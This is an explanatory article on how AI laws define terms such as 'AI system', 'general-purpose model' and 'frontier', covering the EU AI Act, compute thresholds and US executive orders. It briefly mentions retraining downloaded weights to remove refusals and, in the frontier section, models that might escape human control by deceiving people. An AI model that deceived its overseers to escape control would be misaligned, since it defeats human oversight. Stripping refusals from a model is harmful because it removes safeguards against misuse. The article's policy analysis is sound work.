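# Definitions in AI regulation: how the words "frontier", "open source", "weights", "access", "general intelligence" and "ban" shape the policy options

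## What a legal definition does, and what an AI model is made of

Lawmakers use definitions in artificial intelligence (AI) regulation to state what they mean by terms such as "AI system", "frontier model" or "open source". A rule binds only the people, products and acts that its definitions cover, so changing a few words can bring a company under the rule or exempt it. Since about 2019, legislatures and agencies in Europe, the United States, China and elsewhere have written dozens of such definitions, often copying or adapting one another's. The disputes over these definitions are easier to follow with some knowledge of how a definition works in a law and what an AI model physically consists of.

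### The jobs of a definition

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) splits the scope of a law into four questions: what it regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and when. One clause can answer several of them. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, quoted in a revised version of the paper, applied to "providers placing on the market or putting into service AI systems in the Union". "AI systems" defined what was regulated, "providers" defined who had the duties, and "in the Union" defined where they applied. The duties were triggered by placing a system on the market or putting it into service, so a company that built one and did neither would have had no duties under this wording.

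The terms around "AI" can therefore matter as much as the definition of AI itself. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for people who draft and interpret laws, gives "developer" and "deployer" as examples. Two laws may define AI identically but burden different companies if one places duties on the developer that trains a model and the other on the deployer, such as a bank that uses the model to screen loan applications.

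Definitions also determine who is exempt. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in their response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* about the most advanced AI models, list several ways to grant exemptions. A legislature can exempt a whole group, such as small businesses, or give that group lighter duties. It can also let a company apply for an exemption later, for instance after its model has been in use for months without adding to the risk that worried the lawmakers. Arnold and Bernardo think people argue too much over where to set a threshold when they are really worried about one class of company, which an explicit exemption would protect more directly.

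### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park, and lawyers have argued about it ever since. Hart thought the rule plainly covered a car. In a reply, Lon Fuller asked whether it also covered a military truck from the Second World War mounted on a pedestal as a memorial. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999), a law review essay on the puzzle, recounts how later writers added the ambulance, the stroller and the wheelchair.

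A word is vague when people cannot tell whether it covers a case. For example, the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether a stroller is one. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to cover, such as when a ban on vehicles keeps out an ambulance on its way to a patient. It is under-inclusive when it misses cases that the purpose calls for covering. If a council tried to settle what counts as a vehicle by writing "motor vehicle", the ban would let in a horse-drawn carriage.

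A park ordinance in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, defines a vehicle as "a means of conveyance of any kind or nature", except for baby carriages and non-motorised bicycles and tricycles. The definition covers sleds, pushcarts and anything that moves by human muscle alone. Wheelchairs are not among the definition's exceptions, so on a literal reading a wheelchair is a vehicle. Exempting baby carriages by name solved the problem for strollers, but it does not help a visitor who brings something that is not on the list.

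Whether the definition should include sleds depends on the county's aim. It should if the county wants to protect the grass, but not if it wants to keep motor traffic away from children. Schuett measures over- and under-inclusion in this way, against the objective of the rule, so a definition that suits one law can be wrong for another.

The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute is too vague to satisfy due process if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty, which requires that people be able to know precisely what the law demands of them.

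Lawmakers can make a vague definition precise by adding a numerical threshold. Arnold and Bernardo compare such thresholds to speed limits, which governments set all the time even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary. Drivers know exactly what the limit is, but it catches some careful drivers and misses some reckless ones because speed is only a proxy for danger. AI laws with thresholds for the computation used to train a model are similarly clear, but computation is also only a proxy for danger.

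### Who writes the definition, and who can change it

In the United States, a statutory definition is part of a law that Congress or a state legislature has passed. A regulatory definition is part of a rule that an agency, such as the Department of Commerce, has issued under powers that a statute gives it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI on how to define the most advanced models, compares the two. Agencies can write more detailed rules, draw on deeper technical knowledge and revise their work more easily. Statutes are slow and politically difficult to pass, but they have more democratic legitimacy and are harder to overturn in court. Many laws contain a broad definition and leave an agency to write and update a detailed one.

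Amending a definition can still be slow for an American agency, which must normally publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them, publish the final version and then wait another 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. The steps up to the final version take from several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some of this for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China.

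US export controls on supercomputers show what happens when the updating fails. In the 1990s the controls defined a supercomputer by the number of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. This helped for a while, but eventually the measure itself became obsolete. It no longer identified the machines the government cared about, and for several years the controls were, in the paper's words, "ineffective at best".

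American courts have also become less willing to let agencies fill gaps. Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court ended the doctrine in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress had given the Department of Energy power to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department read the phrase to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower is not small. In 2011 the court upheld the rule because it found the statute's definition ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. A court today would be more likely to choose whichever reading it found more faithful to the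 statute.

How much this matters for AI is disputed. After *Loper Bright*, Congress can still explicitly tell an agency to define a particular term, so Adams and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that Congress can no longer pass that job to agencies. But an agency now takes a risk if it merely infers that authority. Even an explicit grant can be too narrow. An agency with the power to update a computation threshold might not be allowed to replace computation with another measure, which would leave it unable to fix the supercomputer problem.

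### The parts of a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes a transformed total to the next layer. With two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the sum is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is an extra constant that people usually count as a weight too. Large models have billions of weights or more. An algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts them during training to improve the model's outputs. The trained weights are a very long list of numbers in a file, which can be copied like any other file.

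The weights are useless without the architecture, which specifies the model's layers and how they connect, and so determines what each weight multiplies. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), the architecture alone helps someone understand how to train similar models, but having the trained weights as well lets anyone run the model or train it further.

Three more ingredients surround these two:

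- Training data is the collection of text, images or other material from which the model learns, often billions or trillions of examples.
- Training code feeds that data to the model, calculates how wrong the output is and changes the weights to reduce the error, over and over. A person who has this code, the architecture and the data (and enough computing power) can repeat the whole process from the start.
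- Deployment code, which engineers also call inference code, loads the finished weights and runs them to answer a request.

Training data leaves traces in the weights that are hard to remove. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that there seems to be no trivial way to remove a piece of information from a trained model without retraining it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, partly over the personal data in its training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and tools for users, but OpenAI never clarified publicly whether it had removed the personal data it had already trained on. The regulator had acted against the service, though part of its complaint concerned what was already in the weights.

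Developers usually train a model in stages. In pretraining, they run the training code on a huge and varied body of data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they or somebody else train the model further on a smaller set of examples, to improve it at a task or to make it refuse dangerous requests. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It requires the teacher's answers but not its weights, so it can work even when the developer keeps the weights private. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples.

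### From model to system

People rarely use a model on its own. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access, content processing and connections to other applications. Developers may also add tools and memory that let the model carry out a task over many steps, and filters that block harmful requests or answers.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that definitions of "AI system" were about twice as common as definitions of "AI model". It proposes that a component of the system is part of the model if it consists of trained parameters (weights). It also counts the architecture as part of the model, since the weights cannot run without it, and assigns everything else to the system.

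| Part | What it is | Where it falls under Sun and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Model |
| Architecture | The exact structure in which the weights operate | Model |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that fine-tuning attaches to an existing model | Model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that accompany each user's request | System |
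| Retrieval database | Documents that the system looks up while answering | System |
| Filter | A check on requests or answers | Depends: a trained filter has weights of its own, a list of banned words has none |
| Interface | The website, app or programming channel | System |

Companies do not keep to this distinction between models and systems. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product. Sun and colleagues accept whatever name a company gives its bundle, as long as an identifiable party bears each duty.

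In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the capacity for sexual content was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court held them responsible based on what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and the configuration of the safety limits. The case shows fairly clearly that the same weights can behave very differently inside different systems.

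The distinction between a model and a system also affects how safeguards are classified. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* treats safety measures as an attribute of the system, because a model on its own lacks the context to judge misuse. That fits filters and user monitoring, but it fits refusals less well, because a developer trains them into the weights and anyone who receives the weights receives them too.

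### Hosted access and downloaded weights

One of the two basic ways to use a model is hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's computers and the user sends requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "hosted access" only for apps and websites, and lists APIs separately.) Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can log it, filter it or cut off the customer, and can replace a faulty model for everyone at once. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API without giving them the weights.

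The alternative is to download the weights and run them on one's own computer or a rented one. Users can then keep sensitive data to themselves and adapt the model freely, for example to a language the developer neglected. The filters and monitoring around the developer's own product do not come with the weights, and a user with some skill can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

A provider can change or withdraw a hosted service. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launch (Stan 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The government's order concerned only foreign nationals, but the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply (Siddiqui 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*). Nobody can change or withdraw a file that others have already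 copied. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they host, which is a real obstacle for casual users, but anyone who saved the file can still run it or post it elsewhere. A developer who finds a flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risks from released weights as international and irreversible. Theft has the same physical effect as a deliberate release, since the thief also has a copy that the developer cannot take back.

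## From AI systems to general-purpose models, 2019 to 2025

Most legal definitions of AI derive from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in May 2019. That definition described an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives and makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence a real or virtual environment. Sun and colleagues traced it back to a standard textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and also traced its influence on the EU and on international and American standards bodies.

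The OECD revised its definition in 2023, and the EU used nearly the same wording in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The table compares the 2019 text, which Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) quote in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, with the Act's definition from the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" |
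| Method | Not specified | The system "infers, from the input it receives", how to generate outputs |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same three, plus "content" |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Varying levels |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | The system "may exhibit adaptiveness" |

Adding "content" made it explicit that programs that write text or draw pictures are AI systems. "Implicit" objectives cover a system that learned its objectives from examples, without anyone writing them down. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system that never changes after release can still qualify. In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on this one-sentence definition. According to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines split it into seven elements.

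The OECD also changed what it meant by a model. Its 2019 and 2022 texts described a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, like a robot's map of a room. By 2024 the OECD was calling a model a "core component" that produces outputs from inputs. Sun and colleagues attribute the change to the technology. A large language model is not obviously a model *of* anything, and people rely on it to do the task itself.

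### Sorting systems by purpose

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would regulate systems according to their intended purpose, with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Software for ranking job applicants would be high-risk even if similar software for sorting holiday photos was not. The final Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a regulator can usually identify the purpose from those documents.

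Regulating AI by its use works badly for a model that can rank applicants, sort photos and write poems. In their histories of several AI definitions for the policy organisation Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues describe how EU lawmakers tried to fit such technology into a framework for narrow uses after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. If duties depend only on what each customer does with the model, they fall on people who know little about how it works. The final Act still has this problem, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system. Lenhart and colleagues repeat an example from Boine and Rolnick, in which a schoolteacher grades students with a language model. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would then be responsible for the risk management and paperwork that the Act requires of a provider.

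Making the model's developer responsible for every possible use is also difficult, because the developer cannot predict them all. If it had to train a separate model for each risky use, the models would no longer be general.

According to Lenhart and colleagues, the EU institutions disagreed about how to regulate general-purpose models. The Parliament wanted public disclosures for all of them, whatever their risk. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred a code of conduct because it worried about the effect on young European companies. The Commission proposed tiers, with heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final Act has tiers.

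### Two tests of whether wording matters

Researchers had meanwhile begun to study how people use the word "AI". Krafft and colleagues surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, recruiting volunteers mainly through mailing lists. In the first survey, 98 researchers judged whether six technologies were AI. They mostly agreed on five. The voice assistant Siri counted as AI for 93% of them, automated licence plate readers for 80%, and software that compares faces with police booking photos for 74%. Only 11% counted an infrared camera, and nobody counted binoculars. They were divided on the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% counted as AI. An earlier study had found that city employees did not think of licence plate readers or the booking photo software as AI, so officials applying a rule about "AI" might have overlooked both.

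The team then sorted definitions of AI into those that compare machines with people and those that compare them with an ideal, such as achieving a specified goal. They examined 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it, and 57% of the definitions in the others compared machines with people. Researchers favoured ideal-type definitions in both surveys. In the first, 72% of those who wrote a definition gave an ideal-type one, but only 18 people wrote one, and the two coders at first agreed on how to classify just 56% of their answers. The second survey is better evidence. In it, 86 researchers chose among ready-made definitions, and 65% picked an ideal-type one.

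Krafft and colleagues worried that defining AI by comparison with people would lead lawmakers to focus on hypothetical machines instead of those already in use. This concern was reasonable for licence plate readers in 2019, but it applies less to chatbots, which fit either kind of definition.

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the effect of the label. They randomly assigned each of 397 people, mostly British, one of ten terms and asked about the thing it named. The term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the thing seemed, but only 11% of the variation in how complex it seemed. People thought "artificial intelligence" was more human-like than most of the other terms, and less controllable than a "computer program". The term made no significant difference to whether they expected the machine to outperform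 a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version a machine assigned him maintenance work, and in the other it evaluated his calls with customers. Some participants read about a human manager instead. The researchers changed only the name of the decision-maker within each version. Overall, participants considered an "algorithm" fairer and more trustworthy than "artificial intelligence". Of the terms for the machine, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating Chris and the worst for assigning his work. The researchers found no effect of terminology on answers to a longer questionnaire about whether the procedure was just.

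These studies cannot show much about legislation. Langer's participants were given no definition, whereas a statute supplies one that replaces the everyday meaning. A court applying the AI Act has to decide whether a system infers outputs from its inputs, even if the company calls it a computer program. Krafft's documents came from governments, companies and campaign groups, and were largely ethics guidelines, not binding law. Neither team tested legislators or measured how many products a given wording would cover. The term used in a bill's title could plausibly affect public support, since many voters will read no further, but testing that would need a different experiment.

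### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI"

In 2021 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The training is usually self-supervised, which means the correct answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label millions of examples by hand. For instance, the training code can hide the next word of a sentence and have the model predict it.

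Later writers stressed different features of foundation models. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) describes them as models that show emergent behaviours, while Sun and colleagues emphasise that people can adapt them. Gupta and colleagues complain that the term spread until it could apply to anything trained on a subjectively large dataset, and that policy documents never specify how much data is "large". They suggest that a term based on usefulness, such as "general purpose", might work better in regulation.

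The EU chose that kind of term. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that

- "displays significant generality",
- can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and
- can be integrated into a variety of other systems or applications.

Self-supervised training on a large amount of data appears in the definition only as an example, so training a model differently does not exempt it. The definition covers models however they are released, including hosted and downloadable ones. It excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

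The original Article 3 defines 68 terms but not "AI model", so the Act specifies what makes a model general without specifying what counts as a model. It defines a "general-purpose AI system" as one that is built on a general-purpose model and can itself serve many purposes, as ChatGPT does. A hiring tool that uses such a model may still be a high-risk system. The Act thus added rules for models and kept the purpose-based rules for systems.

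Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

### The tier for systemic risk

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect their models against theft and hacking, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

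The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model.

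A model can enter this tier in two ways under the classification rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Technical evaluations can show that the model has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission can designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. To simplify the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models in this tier.

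As the field progresses, fewer older models match the most advanced ones, so on a literal reading fewer meet the definition of high-impact capabilities. Yet every model above the threshold of 10^25 operations stays above it. The Commission can change the threshold, but until it does, the presumption may cover models that no longer have high-impact capabilities.

A provider can try to rebut the classification under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. It works as follows:

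1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may submit arguments that this model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk.
3. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the tier.

The provider therefore bears the burden of proof and cannot meet it by merely showing that 10^25 is a poor threshold in general. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

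Critics have raised several objections to this tier. Lenhart and colleagues point out that general-purpose models of any size can cause misinformation, bias and privacy violations, and that a threshold may tempt developers to stay just below it without making their models any safer. They also find the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" confusing. Much older automated systems also discriminated, for example, so it is hard to tell whether discrimination by a new model counts. Participants argued over this while drafting the code of practice that accompanies the Act.

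### The guidelines of July 2025

Developers of smaller models could not easily tell from the phrase "significant generality" whether their models counted as general-purpose. On 18 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

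The guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. A model above it probably counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers use roughly that many operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission gave special weight to language because a model that handles language can communicate, store knowledge and reason, so it can usually do more kinds of task.

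A model that only transcribes speech, sharpens images or composes music is too narrow to count as general-purpose even if its training took more than 10^23 operations, while a model below that threshold can count if it is exceptionally general. The threshold is therefore open to argument and gives companies less certainty than a fixed limit would, but the Commission can revise it without amending the Act. Lenhart and colleagues think this flexibility is understandable but doubt that the guidance will keep up with the leading developers. They also note that the Commission did not explain what "competently" means. A model that performs many tasks badly might escape the definition, although poor performance can be a reason to regulate.

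The guidelines also cover when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. If all such companies did, thousands of small firms would have to document models they had barely changed, but if none did, a company could retrain a model almost from scratch and have no obligations. Under the Commission's indicative test, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24. When the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 if the original is in the systemic-risk tier and a third of 10^23 if it is not. A company that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model in this way has to document only its own modification.

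Most fine-tuning uses far less than a third, so few modifiers will qualify as providers. The test is easy to apply, but it measures effort rather than the change in the model's behaviour. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model to stop refusing requests would not normally become its provider.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" unchanged and kept the 10^25 presumption. It delayed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

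One amendment makes the definition of "safety component" depend more on intended purpose. AI can be high-risk when it serves as a safety component of a product, and lawmakers feared that the old definition was too broad. A component now fulfils a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient does not fulfil a safety function, but it can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone.

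In another amendment, the EU banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A ban based on intended purpose alone would have missed a general image generator whose provider never advertised this use. The ban therefore also covers providers whose systems can foreseeably and reproducibly make such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

### How far other jurisdictions agree

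In 2023 The Future Society, a think tank, reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions and found that they mixed up foundation models, generative AI and general-purpose systems. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement in official texts. They covered the EU and nineteen countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China, where companies build most of the leading models.

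Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a related class such as generative AI. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Fifteen of the seventeen rely on a written description, the type of content a model produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability threshold and a power to designate models, so in most places a developer has to judge for itself whether its model fits the definition.

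The descriptions differ a good deal. Schwab and colleagues checked 52 definitions for six features, among them large scale, training on unlabelled data and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. More than two thirds did not mention the variety of tasks, which is the core of the EU's concept. Eighteen had none of the six features, because they defined generative AI by its outputs. Only the EU's definitions covered all six, partly because the researchers drew some of the features from the AI Act. The EU was also alone in separating models from systems in binding law. Elsewhere it is often unclear whether a rule applies to the company that trains a model or to the one that builds a product with it.

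Only five of the twenty binding instruments in the sample defined general-purpose AI, compared with nearly half of the strategies, guidance documents and other non-binding texts. Schwab and colleagues regard this as a mismatch, because the texts with the least consequence are the most precise. But some binding rules may not need the definition, because they place duties on people whom the law can identify in another way. A Brazilian election rule from 2026, for example, applies to whoever distributes synthetic campaign material. It can work without defining general-purpose AI, but it places no duty on the developer of the model that made the material.

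## How "frontier" became a number, 2023 to 2024

While the EU was negotiating its rules for general-purpose models, researchers and officials in Britain and the United States were using a different term, "frontier AI". In July 2023, a team of 24 from universities, think tanks, a law firm and companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft proposed a definition in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Such a model might help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, or escape human control by deceiving people.

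The word "could" matters because many of the precautions Anderljung and colleagues wanted would begin before anyone knew what a model could do. They did not think any existing model was dangerous enough, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might be. The word "foundation" excludes narrow models, however harmful, and they wanted more targeted laws for those. One example was a drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for toxic molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons.

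Others used "frontier" in a relative sense. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adapted a definition the British government wrote for its 2023 AI Safety Summit. It covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under this definition, some systems always count as frontier, even if all of them are harmless, and a system stops counting when newer ones surpass it. A definition based on danger might cover no models, or might keep covering an old one. Some of the 2023 team preferred a definition closer to the relative sense because a regulator could then decide whether a rule applied without first judging how dangerous the model was.

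### The search for a legal test

Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was too imprecise for binding law, and used an appendix to look for a better one. They wanted rules that could cover training as well as release, so a developer had to be able to tell in advance whether a planned model would fall under them. That is hard to do with a test of capabilities, which people can measure only once the model exists. The appendix weighs several approaches:

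| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List of dangerous capabilities | An expert regulator writes the list and revises it | Developers still cannot tell which training runs it covers, and the regulator may keep expanding it |
| Risk factors in a statute | The legislature tells the regulator to weigh the scale and probability of harm | The estimates would be very difficult and contentious |
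| Compute threshold | The rule covers any foundation model trained with more than, say, 10^26 operations | Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations |
| Comparison with a known safe model | The rule covers only models likely to outperform the most capable model shown to be safe | A new model may be riskier because of a better algorithm or dataset, even if it is smaller |

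A rule that compares new models with a known safe model would update automatically. Each time testers showed that a more capable model was safe, the rule would stop covering all weaker models. But the regulator would have to distinguish trivial differences between models from risky ones, using information that developers may want to keep secret.

The appendix also suggests lowering the compute threshold automatically as models improve on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. A developer could release the weights of a model just below the threshold, and someone else could then train it further until it passed. To address this, the appendix suggests some minimal requirements for releasing models that used a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold amount.

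The paper offers 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, including for a blanket exemption that would reassure small companies and academics that the rules did not apply to them, but it never argues that danger begins there. Training a model of that size would have cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation and wrote that "none of the approaches we describe here seem fully satisfying".

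### Counting the operations

Lawmakers chose the compute threshold anyway, and it had practical advantages. Large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them carefully and can estimate the number of operations before they start. In 2023 there was also good evidence that more training compute produced better models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had trained many language models of different sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%.

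This regularity concerns prediction, but regulators care about particular abilities, such as finding flaws in software. Anderljung and colleagues warned that loss, the measure of prediction error, was an unreliable guide to performance on individual tasks, and that some abilities might appear unexpectedly as models grew.

For a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, a short formula gives the approximate training compute:

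C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights (parameters) that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in training. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a coding model, explains where the 6 comes from. To process a token, the computer does two operations for each weight, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more per weight as it works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the weights. The approximation comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who left out a part of the calculation that depends on the length of the text because it was relatively small in their models.

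Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights and uses all of them for every token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Meta reports the same figure. It is almost four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but well below the American threshold of 10^26.

Kimi K2, a later Chinese model, has more than twice as many weights but took far fewer operations to train. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that much of the network consists of separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the details: 384 blocks, of which the model selects eight per token, so that only about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights are active at a time. Its developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

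6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24

This is below both thresholds. Mistakenly using the total number of weights would give 9.7 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold and just below the American one. The standard practice for such models is to count active weights, as *UberWeb* (2026) does in its estimates for a range of open models. The table adds one of those models, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-3, whose figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

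| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10^23 | No | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's weights, but training it took more than five times as many operations because it used far more text. A threshold based on the number of weights would have ranked GPT-3 higher.

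Outsiders can roughly check training compute by counting chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, 10,000 chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations. A cloud company that rents out the chips can do this calculation without seeing the customer's code or data.

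But in 2024 there was no standard way to measure training compute, and people disagreed about which stages of training to include. A recital in the EU AI Act counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that the research on scaling was about pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they also present evidence that improvements made after pretraining could raise a model's capabilities as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and their count would not reflect any of that gain.

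### "Dual-use foundation models" in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed an order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It did not use the word "frontier" for the models it was worried about. It called them "dual-use foundation models" and required all of the following:

- The developer trained the model on broad data, generally with self-supervision.
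- The model has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

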